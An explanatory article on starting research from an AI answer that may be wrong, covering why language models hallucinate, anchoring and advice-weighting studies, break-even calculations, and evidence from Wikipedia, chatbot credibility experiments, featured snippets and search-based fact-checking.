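# Starting research from an AI answer that may be wrong

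## What a wrong first answer can do to an inquiry

People with a question increasingly begin by reading an AI system's answer. They may ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or search Google and read the AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links that appears on many results pages. Both provide a starting answer, which is the first answer a person sees on a question before doing any research of their own. Encyclopedia articles and search results have provided starting answers for much longer, and they can be wrong too.

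Psychologists and computer scientists study how far a starting AI answer pulls people's final judgement towards it, and whether people check it. They also compare starting from an AI answer with starting from other places, including no answer at all. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with planted errors, which are wrong AI answers that the experimenters show on purpose. The experimenters choose the error rate, and it is often far higher than that of current systems. Such experiments can measure the effect of one wrong answer well, but they are a poor measure of the average effect of starting with AI, which depends on how often the answers are right.

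### Where wrong AI answers come from

Nearly all of these answers come from a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text and can answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next. Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model produces its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Whatever it has learned about a politician's birthday is stored in the same numbers as its grammar, not in a separate list of facts.

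The first stage of training produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by linking the task of writing valid statements to the task of sorting statements into valid and false. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. In a simplified setting, they show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times.

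Later training ought to remove such errors, for instance by teaching the model to reply "I don't know", but the usual way of scoring models discourages that reply. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the scoring to a multiple-choice exam, where a guess may earn a mark and a blank earns nothing. On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first. Both models are now old, but later ones also guess, some far more than others.

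Many systems search the web before answering. The software adds the text of the pages it finds to the question, and the model writes its answer from that text. This helps with recent events and obscure facts. But a page may be wrong, out of date, or about another person with the same name, and the model can write more than the page supports. Kalai and colleagues also point out that no search can find a birthday that nobody has listed, and that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess in such cases.

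A wrong answer looks much like a right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. One named an investment fund supposedly listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

### Anchoring

People's final judgements tend to stay closer to the first value or answer they saw than the evidence warrants, an effect usually called anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. They had people watch a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each person said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy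 did not reduce the gap.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by insufficient adjustment. A person starts at 65, decides that this is too high, moves down and stops too early. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes how later psychologists spelled out this process as a loop. The person checks whether the current number seems plausible, and if it doesn't, shifts it a step and checks again until one does. A range of numbers will seem plausible to someone who does not know the answer. If that range is 20% to 50%, a person coming down from 65 stops near 50 and a person coming up from 10 stops near 20.

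On this account, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor because they have time for fewer steps. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people, publicly registering their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was about double or half the true length. Estimates were 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long on average. A two-minute limit roughly halved the time people took but did not significantly widen this gap. People under the limit reported feeling no more rushed than the others, so the test was weaker than intended. The other three studies found no effect of time either, and in two of them, which used unusual response formats, anchoring itself mostly disappeared. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of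 the model, though they still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

A rival account is that an anchor affects which evidence people bring to mind. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that people think of how the thing they are judging resembles the anchor and neglect how it differs. For example, someone who has just seen a low price for a bus trip pictures diesel fumes and hard plastic seats, while someone who has seen a high price pictures a luxurious tour bus. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, who asked some people whether the mean annual temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C, and others whether it was above or below 20°C. People asked about 5°C were then faster at recognising words such as "cold" and "snow", and people asked about 20°C were faster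 at recognising "hot" and "sun". In Chapman and Johnson's own experiments, prompting people to think of differences from the anchor reduced its effect. Prompting them to think of similarities changed nothing, presumably because they were already doing that.

Röseler and colleagues regard the best-known version of the biased-search account as falsified and cite later work that failed to support it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found a pattern that fits this account less well than two others, adjustment and "noise". According to the noise account, the less sure people are of a quantity, the wider the range of numbers they find plausible and the more an anchor can shift their estimate.

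The dispute matters to anyone who starts from an AI answer. If people stop adjusting too early, more effort should help. If their mental search is slanted toward the answer they already have, extra effort may go into finding more support for it, and deliberately looking for reasons it might be wrong would help more. The same slant can affect a web search when a reader types the words of the starting answer into a search engine and collects pages that agree with it. But the anchoring experiments may not carry over directly to research, because in most of them people made a quick numerical guess and looked nothing up, so they could not correct the anchor from outside. Someone doing research can check the starting answer against other sources.

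Anchoring in general is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large for psychology and stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to print positive results. It also finds that the effect shrinks or vanishes in some conditions, including when the anchor is a random number. A forum post, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, describes two experiments in which researchers rolled dice in front of participants to produce the anchor, then asked what price they would accept for a product. Neither experiment found any anchoring. Anchors also affect estimates of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of babies born per day, more than estimates of familiar ones, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. These findings are what one would expect if people often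 treat the anchor as a hint, which is a sensible thing to do.

### Whether following AI advice is anchoring

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) raises this objection to research on AI. The wheel of fortune carried no information about Africa, so it was a mistake to let it influence an estimate. An AI answer usually does carry information, and a person who gave it no weight would be ignoring evidence.

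Collins discusses a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class while seeing an AI system's prediction. The experimenters told them that the system was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure. In the main task of the second experiment, the system was right only about 60% of the time. When it was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who did not. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias, but Collins argues that the workers acted reasonably given the information they had.

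Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a worker alone is right 60% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. When the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the probability that they disagree and the AI is right is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the probability that they disagree and the worker is right is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The AI is therefore right in 79% of disagreements, and switching to its answer is sensible. If the AI's true accuracy is 60%, both probabilities are 0.24 and switching doesn't help, so the workers' mistake was to believe what the experimenters told them about its accuracy.

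In the same experiment, workers who saw the AI's predictions did markedly better than those who did not on the cases where the AI was right, a benefit that the label "anchoring bias" leaves out. In conditions where workers were less likely to follow wrong predictions, they were also less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks "insufficient anchoring" is the more common problem, because on most statistical tasks the AI beats the person and the person's corrections make things worse. In support he cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

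I would be wrong to conclude from this that people only ever follow AI for good reasons.

People's estimates still move somewhat towards an initial answer when they have no good reason to trust it. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, the anchor came from participants' social security numbers. According to *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, about a third of the participants thought the number was informative, but their estimates followed it far less closely than everyone else's did. If people were treating the number as a hint, those who thought it informative should have followed it more closely. In other experiments, people were told that advice was useless, and their estimates still moved towards it. Someone who reads an AI answer probably updates sensibly and is also pulled somewhat further than the evidence justifies. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to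 know how good the advice is and what the participants had reason to believe about it.

Researchers who study advice measure the movement itself, with a ratio they call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a river is 2,000 km long, reads an AI answer of 3,000 km and settles on 2,400 km. They moved 400 km of the 1,000 km towards the AI's answer, so the weight they gave its advice is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

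Whether a weight of 0.4 on the advice is too much or too little depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. If both estimates have independent errors that lean neither high nor low, the weight on the advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is V / (V + A), where V is the variance of the person's errors and A is the variance of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half the size of the person's, their variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 0.8, so a person who moves only 0.4 of the way gives the advice too little weight. A figure near 0.5 therefore cannot establish a bias by itself, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes such a figure as a moderate anchoring effect.

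The ratio requires an initial estimate, and a person who begins with the AI's answer never made one. To study starting answers, researchers therefore have to compare people who saw the answer with people who did not. Many answers are also not numbers, so the ratio does not apply to them. When a person can only accept or reject an answer, researchers count overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Both terms describe outcomes. Someone who accepts every answer from a source that is right 95% of the time overrelies on one question in twenty, but may still be behaving sensibly. Being more suspicious of every answer reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Verification, which means checking an answer against another source, such as a cited page or a fresh search, can in principle reduce both.

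### When starting from the answer pays

A short calculation shows how these quantities fit together. Let p be the chance that the starting answer is right. Let k be the chance that the person ends up right when it is right, and r the chance that they end up right when it is wrong. Let b be the accuracy they would reach without it. Starting from the answer improves accuracy if

pk + (1 − p)r > b

and, as long as k is larger than r, the break-even point is

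p* = (b − r) / (k − r).

In an invented example, people are right 60% of the time without an AI answer (b = 0.60), 95% of the time when they start from a correct one (k = 0.95), and 25% of the time when they start from a wrong one (r = 0.25). A wrong starting answer is then very damaging, but the AI still has to be right only half the time for people to do as well on average as they would without it. The break-even accuracy is (b − r) / (k − r) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. If better checking raises r to 0.45, the break-even accuracy falls to 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

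The table adds a third invented case, in which people distrust every answer equally. They reject more of the wrong answers, but also many of the right ones.

| Invented case (b = 0.60) | k | r | Break-even p* | Accuracy at p = 0.50 | Accuracy at p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little checking | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Better checking | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| General distrust | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

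An experiment that plants errors in half of the answers corresponds to the p = 0.50 column. In that column, starting with AI seems pointless for people who check little, and general distrust seems harmless. With a system that is right nine times in ten, people who check little gain 28 percentage points over working without it, while distrustful people gain only 12. At that accuracy, people must gain nine points of r for each point of k they lose through suspicion just to break even.

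Studies seldom report all four quantities. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants averaged 45.7% accuracy before they read an AI system's analysis and 57.5% afterwards, yet all but one of the models also caused non-trivial harm. Participants had already answered once, so the analysis was not strictly a starting answer. The gain of nearly 12 points combines cases where the AI helped with cases where it misled, and would change with a different mix of questions.

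The value of b also needs care, because people working alone may do worse than usual on the questions that AI gets wrong. A fact that appears only once in the training text, for example, may also be hard to find by searching. If people would get 40% of those questions right instead of their usual 60%, and r is 0.25, a wrong starting answer lowers their accuracy by 15 points. Using their overall average would put the loss at 35 points. People may also do better than usual on these questions, as when the AI fails on something that any local resident could have answered.

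People want to save time as well as get a right answer. If a person values the minutes saved at, say, 7% of the value of a right answer, the bar drops from 0.60 to 0.53 and the first break-even above falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The minutes may be worth far more than 7% for an idle question and almost nothing for a question about a drug dose.

The calculation also counts a wrong conclusion and no conclusion as the same failure, much as the model rankings do. Imagine a group that, without AI, ends up right on 60% of questions, wrong on 10% and undecided on 30%. With a starting answer that is right half the time, the same group might still be right on 60% but wrong on the other 40%, leaving it with four times as many false beliefs at the same accuracy.

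## Wikipedia as a first stop

Researchers have studied Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, more than any other imperfect starting point for research. Since 2001, its readers have faced much the same problem as people who ask a chatbot. The answer they get is fluent and usually right, but they can't name its author.

### Where students begin

In spring 2009, Head and Eisenberg surveyed about 2,300 students at six US colleges, including Harvard and three community colleges, and held focus groups with 86 students for *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research* (2010). Their university, the University of Washington, notes that the average grade was a B+ and that the study left out first-year students at the four-year colleges, so the sample leans towards experienced and fairly successful students.

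Campus Technology's *8 in 10 Students Turn to Wikipedia for Research* (2010) reports that 82% of the students used Wikipedia for background or a summary of a topic, and 52% used it frequently even when an instructor advised against it. They said they used it because it gave them a head start (76%), was easy to use (69%), helped them with the vocabulary of a topic (67%) and was written in a way they could understand (64%). Its links to sources mattered to 54%. Most used it early in a project, with 40% turning to it at the very beginning, 30% near the beginning and only 2% towards the end.

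Students called this "presearch", meaning getting the big picture of a topic before starting more focused research. *Finding context* (Head and Eisenberg, 2009) lists it among the workarounds that students had taught themselves. The 2010 paper concludes that research "may begin with Wikipedia, but it rarely ends there", a line that the teacher MacKenty (2010) reprints with approval in *Why Wikipedia?*. This fits Head and Eisenberg's survey, in which Wikipedia ranked sixth of fifteen background sources, at 85%, behind course readings (97%), Google (95%), research databases (93%), the library catalogue and instructors.

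These findings are all self-reported, and students who go on to other sources are not necessarily checking the first one. In *Googlepedia*, McClure followed a first-year student named Edward who began an essay on outsourcing with the Wikipedia article. Edward chose further sources from its links, largely by their titles, and settled on one after three paragraphs because it cited two studies from Duke University. He then looked for the original studies, but saw no reason to use the library's databases and admitted that he would not have used them without McClure's intervention. A student like Edward could truthfully report in a survey that he used several sources, even though he had reached them all through the first.

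In a later study, *Authority, Context and Containers*, Connaway, Valenza and colleagues (2019) gave 175 students, from fourth grade to graduate school, a simulated page of Google results about Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades. The students thought aloud while they picked the results they found helpful, then said which of those they would cite and how credible each one was. Students with more education were more likely to pick the Wikipedia article as helpful, but less likely to call it citable. Of the students who found it helpful, 27% would cite it, according to *The Wikipedia research conundrum*, an account by OCLC, the library organisation that took part in the study.

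Ninety-nine of the students mentioned that anyone can edit Wikipedia, but knowing why the article might be wrong did not measurably change whether they started from it. More than half of these students picked it, compared with 54% of those who did not mention open editing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Isn't it time to stop Wikipedia shaming?* (School Library Journal, 2019) includes students' remarks that show two ways of being careful. Many of the younger pupils applied a rule about the whole site that they had learned from parents and teachers. One middle-school pupil gave the article two out of five for credibility because "I have trust issues with it". Graduate students were more inclined to judge the article itself, and one described reading two paragraphs, looking up the journal papers cited there and trusting the text if they supported it. The pupils' rule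 is a real-life example of general distrust. Readers can use the graduate student's method to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it takes much longer. The simulation ended once students had made their choices, so nobody knows how many would have followed the references in practice.

### How accurate it is, and who checks

The journal *Nature* ran the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy in 2005. It sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. Across 42 pairs, the experts found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in *Britannica*, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each. *Britannica* disputed the method, and Wikipedia's articles have changed a great deal since. An article makes dozens or hundreds of statements,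 so even with four faults, any given statement has a high chance of being right. These per-article counts can't be compared directly with a chatbot's error rate, which researchers usually measure per question.

Readers almost never follow the references. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged reference clicks on English Wikipedia for four weeks in spring 2019, along with a one-third sample of page views. On pages with at least one linked reference, readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views, about one in 350. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Of the 24 million web addresses cited in articles, 93% received no clicks during the four weeks. Desktop readers more often rested the mouse on a footnote number, which opens a small box describing the source; they did this in 1.4% of page views.

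Readers who don't click on references are not necessarily gullible, since many visits are idle and some readers will have checked a fact with a fresh search, which the logs do not record. Piccardi and colleagues found that readers clicked on references more than twice as often in short articles (0.68%) as in long ones (0.27%) matched on topic, popularity and number of references. When they compared shorter and longer versions of the same article six months apart, the longer version drew fewer clicks. They conclude that people mostly go to the references when the article lacks what they came for. Many of the clicks are therefore searches for more information, so the share of views in which someone clicks to verify a statement must be below 0.29%.

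### What helps a reader check

Wikipedia gives readers several ways to judge how reliable an article is. Footnotes link individual sentences to their sources. An editor who doubts a sentence but cannot fix it can tag it "citation needed" or put a banner at the top of the article warning that it lacks sources or takes sides. The history page keeps earlier versions with the time and author of each change, so a reader can check how long a surprising claim has been there. On the talk page, editors argue about what the article should contain. School Library Journal also lists two icons, a bronze star for articles that editors consider polished and a padlock for disputed articles that they have protected.

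Few readers use Wikipedia's less visible tools, such as its history and discussion pages. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Wikipedia’s Editing Process Is Still a Mystery to Students* describes a study of 210 students who looked for information online. Most used Wikipedia at some point, but none opened either kind of page.

Readers can still benefit from these tools because the page is public and stable. Everyone who opens the article sees the same text until somebody changes it, so one reader who notices an error can correct it for all later readers. The click rate is tiny, but *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports more than 14 million reference clicks in a month. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded everyone who edited during the period from their data, and editors presumably do much of the checking. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person. When the three chatbots each invented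 a different meaning for PGGB, there was no shared page to correct, and a user who caught one of the mistakes could not tag it for the next user.

This protection is weakest on rarely read articles. About 83% of the articles in the 2019 data had fewer than 300 views in the month. At the overall rate, such an article would get less than one view with a reference click, although the rate is somewhat higher on less popular pages. Edutopia's *Teaching Students How to Use Wikipedia as a Tool for Research* describes an article that falsely linked John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, to the Kennedy assassination. The claim stayed up for 132 days. An error can also spread even when editors remove it quickly. McClure recounts how a Dublin student added an invented quotation to the article on the composer Maurice Jarre within hours of his death. Editors soon removed it, but several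 newspapers had already printed it. Fewer visitors also means fewer chances to catch an error, so the fall in page views after ChatGPT's release, which Bayer reports in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, may reduce accuracy too.

### The same text as a page, a chat and a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an error looks more believable coming from a chatbot than from an encyclopedia. In two preregistered experiments, 1,222 people in the UK received short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died on the *Titanic*. The wording was the same in each format, but one group read the answers as Wikipedia pages, one watched ChatGPT type them out and one heard Amazon's voice assistant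 Alexa speak them. In the second experiment, half the participants received versions without the brand names.

Half the answers were accurate. The others contained two to four planted errors, some of which a reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed.

Participants rated accurate answers as more credible than inaccurate ones, and the chatbot and voice versions as more credible overall than the encyclopedia page. Accuracy had a larger effect than presentation, and brand names made no difference. The effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared (where 0.01 counts as small and 0.14 as large), were 0.22 for accuracy and 0.11 for presentation in the first experiment, and 0.06 and 0.03 in the second.

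The evidence is less firm on whether a chat window makes errors harder to spot. The gap between ratings of accurate and inaccurate text was reliably smaller for the voice than for the encyclopedia page in both experiments, but for the chatbot only in the second (p = 0.029, against p = 0.21 in the first). Anderl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Martin Huschens and colleagues that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia and ChatGPT when the conversational style was less prominent.

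Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than the other kinds of source, but they gave the encyclopedia version of the same text the lowest credibility ratings. Someone who says they are wary of chatbots may therefore still believe a particular chatbot answer.

Participants only watched or listened. They did not ask the questions and could not follow a reference or open an article's history, so the encyclopedia page lacked most of what makes it checkable. The researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking facts up during the experiment, about 7% of recruits each time. That share did not differ detectably between the three formats, so the encyclopedia look did not seem to encourage checking, and the chat window did not seem to discourage it. The chatbot recordings imitated ChatGPT as it was in March 2023, a few months after its release. The model's age matters little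 for the errors, since the researchers wrote those themselves, but people may have grown used to chatbots since then.

### Reading the passages or reading the explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023; published 2024) also varied the content. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true and half false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. One group saw only the claim. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had ranked most relevant, which together averaged nearly 1,900 words. A third group saw the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation, which the model had written from the same ten paragraphs. The model, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

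On average, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But the results differed greatly between the claims that ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, with no single verdict, and a further group saw the passages and the explanation together.

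| What people saw | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got right | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People with a wrong explanation were right only 35% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they saw no reason to look harder. Many wrote that the explanation seemed convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The claims with wrong explanations were also somewhat harder, since the accuracy of people with no help fell from 61% to 49% on them. Allowing for this, a wrong explanation lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points,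 from 49% to 35%.

Showing people arguments for both sides removed the harm from wrong explanations, but accuracy fell by 14 points on the claims where the plain explanation was right. People who saw the explanation together with the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages. They were still right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. They may have anchored on ChatGPT's verdict, though with 16 people in each group the gap could be chance.

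Compared with the passages, the explanation gained 8 points when it was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. The gains and losses therefore balance when the model is right roughly 19 / (8 + 19) = 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, only just above that. The study was small, so the 8-point gain is uncertain. If the true gain were 4 points, the break-even would be 83%.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and a current one should get more of these claims right. If the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in 2023, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with the explanation and about 78% with the passages. But people might catch fewer of a newer model's mistakes. Among those who saw through a wrong explanation, the most common reason, at 41%, was that it contradicted itself, as when ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported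 it. Better models contradict themselves less often. In the worst case, people would catch none of the errors. Accuracy would then fall by 54 points instead of 19 when the explanation was wrong, and the model would have to be right 87% of the time to match the passages.

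## Search snippets and ordinary search results

Before they had AI summaries, search engines already answered questions directly with featured snippets, which are sometimes wrong. A featured snippet is a short extract from one web page, shown in a box above the other results, roughly where Google's AI Overview now appears.

### One boxed answer

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the UK whether four medical treatments work, before and after showing them a page of search results. Most people in a pilot survey had been unsure about all four. The researchers took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. Sealants prevent tooth decay and melatonin helps with jet lag, but antioxidants don't help female subfertility and traction doesn't help low back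 pain.

Each participant saw a different kind of results page for each question. One page had ten ordinary results. The others had nine ordinary results below a snippet, which gave the correct answer, the wrong answer, or the opposite of what the participant had just said. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect results on the pages and varied which question went with which kind of page. Participants rated the credibility of every result but could not open them.

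| Results page | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Snippet contradicting the person | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 |

Seeing one wrong snippet roughly halved the share of people with the right answer. People who saw it were exactly as confident as people who had seen a correct one. Among those who were unsure to begin with, 80% ended up wrong after seeing the wrong snippet, compared with 44% of those who had been confident. Seeing ten ordinary search results also made people more confident but no more accurate.

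The published significance tests overstate the strength of these results. The largest test statistic is impossible with 96 pairs of answers, and all four match what one gets by counting each answer ten times, once for every result on the page. With each answer counted once, the fall after a wrong snippet is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence for a rise after a correct snippet is weaker (p about 0.03), and the small falls in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

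The number of people who switched answers can also be calculated from the same statistics. Of the 58 people who were right and then saw an incorrect snippet, 29 (50%) changed to the wrong answer. Of the 38 who were wrong and then saw a correct snippet, 23 (61%) changed to the right answer. People were therefore not much good at telling correct snippets from incorrect ones.

A snippet would have to be right 78% of the time to be worth showing, according to the break-even formula with b = 65.6% (ordinary results), k = 75.0% and r = 32.3%. But participants happened to know more at the start on the questions where they saw no snippet, and comparing changes in accuracy instead of final scores lowers the figure to 58%. Both figures are rough, and they apply to hard questions and to pages with as many wrong results as right ones. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the snippet,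 so the snippet was not strictly their starting answer.

### Topics with no right answer

Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested featured snippets on debated topics in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*. They recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views on whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist, or whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each person saw search results on one topic and, this time, could open them. Every page on a topic had the same four opinionated results at the top, two for and two against, but the pages differed in which of the four came first, in the snippet box.

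On a seven-point scale, people moved 0.55 points towards agreement after reading a snippet in favour and 0.28 points towards disagreement after reading one against. Bink and colleagues also sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and functional. Of 99 people who had not used the snippet's kind of argument beforehand, 32 used it afterwards. The researchers compare this 32% with a one-in-seven chance, which is a low baseline because some kinds of argument are much more common than others on a given topic.

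When someone leaned one way and the snippet leaned the other, they switched to the snippet's side in only 14% of cases. Participants' written comments suggest that many had thought about what they read, and one doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. Still, only 18% opened any result, and about half of all clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Not every shift should be counted as a mistake, since a person with no firm view may have been persuaded by a good argument.

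### The pull of the top position

A featured snippet appears in a box at the top of the results, and neither study can show whether the box or the position matters more. Earlier eye-tracking experiments tested position without the box.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had Cornell University students use Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. One group saw the results in Google's own order, while software secretly swapped the top two results for a second group and reversed the whole list for a third. Independent judges rated how promising each result looked.

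When the top two were swapped and the judges preferred the lower one, students clicked only the upper result 10 times and only the lower one 7 times. When the judges preferred the upper result, the count was 15 to 1. Students evidently noticed quality, but being first could make up for a result being worse. Students given the reversed list looked further down, and their average click moved from about the third result to the fourth. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), a later paper from the same team, reports that students examined the degraded pages more closely but still did less well. The numbers are very small, since only 16 students gave usable eye recordings.

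Clicking the top result is a sensible habit if Google usually ranks the best one first. The students had no reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the order, and they trusted it much as people trust an anchor that looks like a hint.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Position again had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. Google's best result drew up to 80% of first clicks at the top of the page and about 50% at the bottom. Position still affected clicks on the bottom five results, which nobody clicked in the normal order, but some of which drew up to 10% of first clicks when they were moved to the top.

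The students may have been unusually good at this, as most were studying library and information management or a related subject. Also, half the tasks asked them to find a particular page, such as the homepage of a Hamburg zoo, which is easy to recognise from its title. It is harder to tell from a search result whether traction helps back pain.

### Searching to check a news story

Guides to spotting false news often tell people to search for more information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments. They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and had a panel of usually five or six professional fact-checkers rate each one as "true", "false or misleading" or "impossible to determine". The panel's most common rating became the article's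 verdict. Participants chose from the same three options.

The first experiment recruited 3,006 people in the United States and gave each of them three articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search for evidence before judging the articles. This raised the chance of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%, which is the study's best-known result. Together, the two figures imply that people who were not encouraged to search rated false articles as true about 30% of the time.

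In the second, third and fourth experiments, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The third used the same articles as the second, but some months later, when fact-checkers had had time to publish. The fourth used only stories about COVID-19. The fifth compared separate groups again and used a browser extension to record Google's results.

| Experiment | Change in false stories rated true | Change in true stories rated true |
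|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 stories | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their verdict the other way. The fifth experiment's figure of 10.7 points is the least reliable of the five, because 62% of the people told to search, who had to use an awkward extension, dropped out, compared with 20% of the others.

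Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to "data voids", subjects or phrases for which a search engine can find little reliable material. A false story often uses wording that mainstream outlets avoid, and low-quality sites copy stories from one another. A search can then return several pages that seem to support the story.

The recorded searches fit this explanation. Aslett and colleagues used scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100, and counted sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of people searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only highly rated ones. However, people chose their own search terms, so this comparison was not randomised.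 Someone already inclined to believe a story may search using its wording and also be easier to convince.

### How the claim gets into the search box

About 9% of the searches consisted of the false article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of all other searches. Excluding the article from the results lowers the figures to 57% and 18%, so people were mostly finding other pages that agreed with it.

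One article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates had put the United States at risk of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered".

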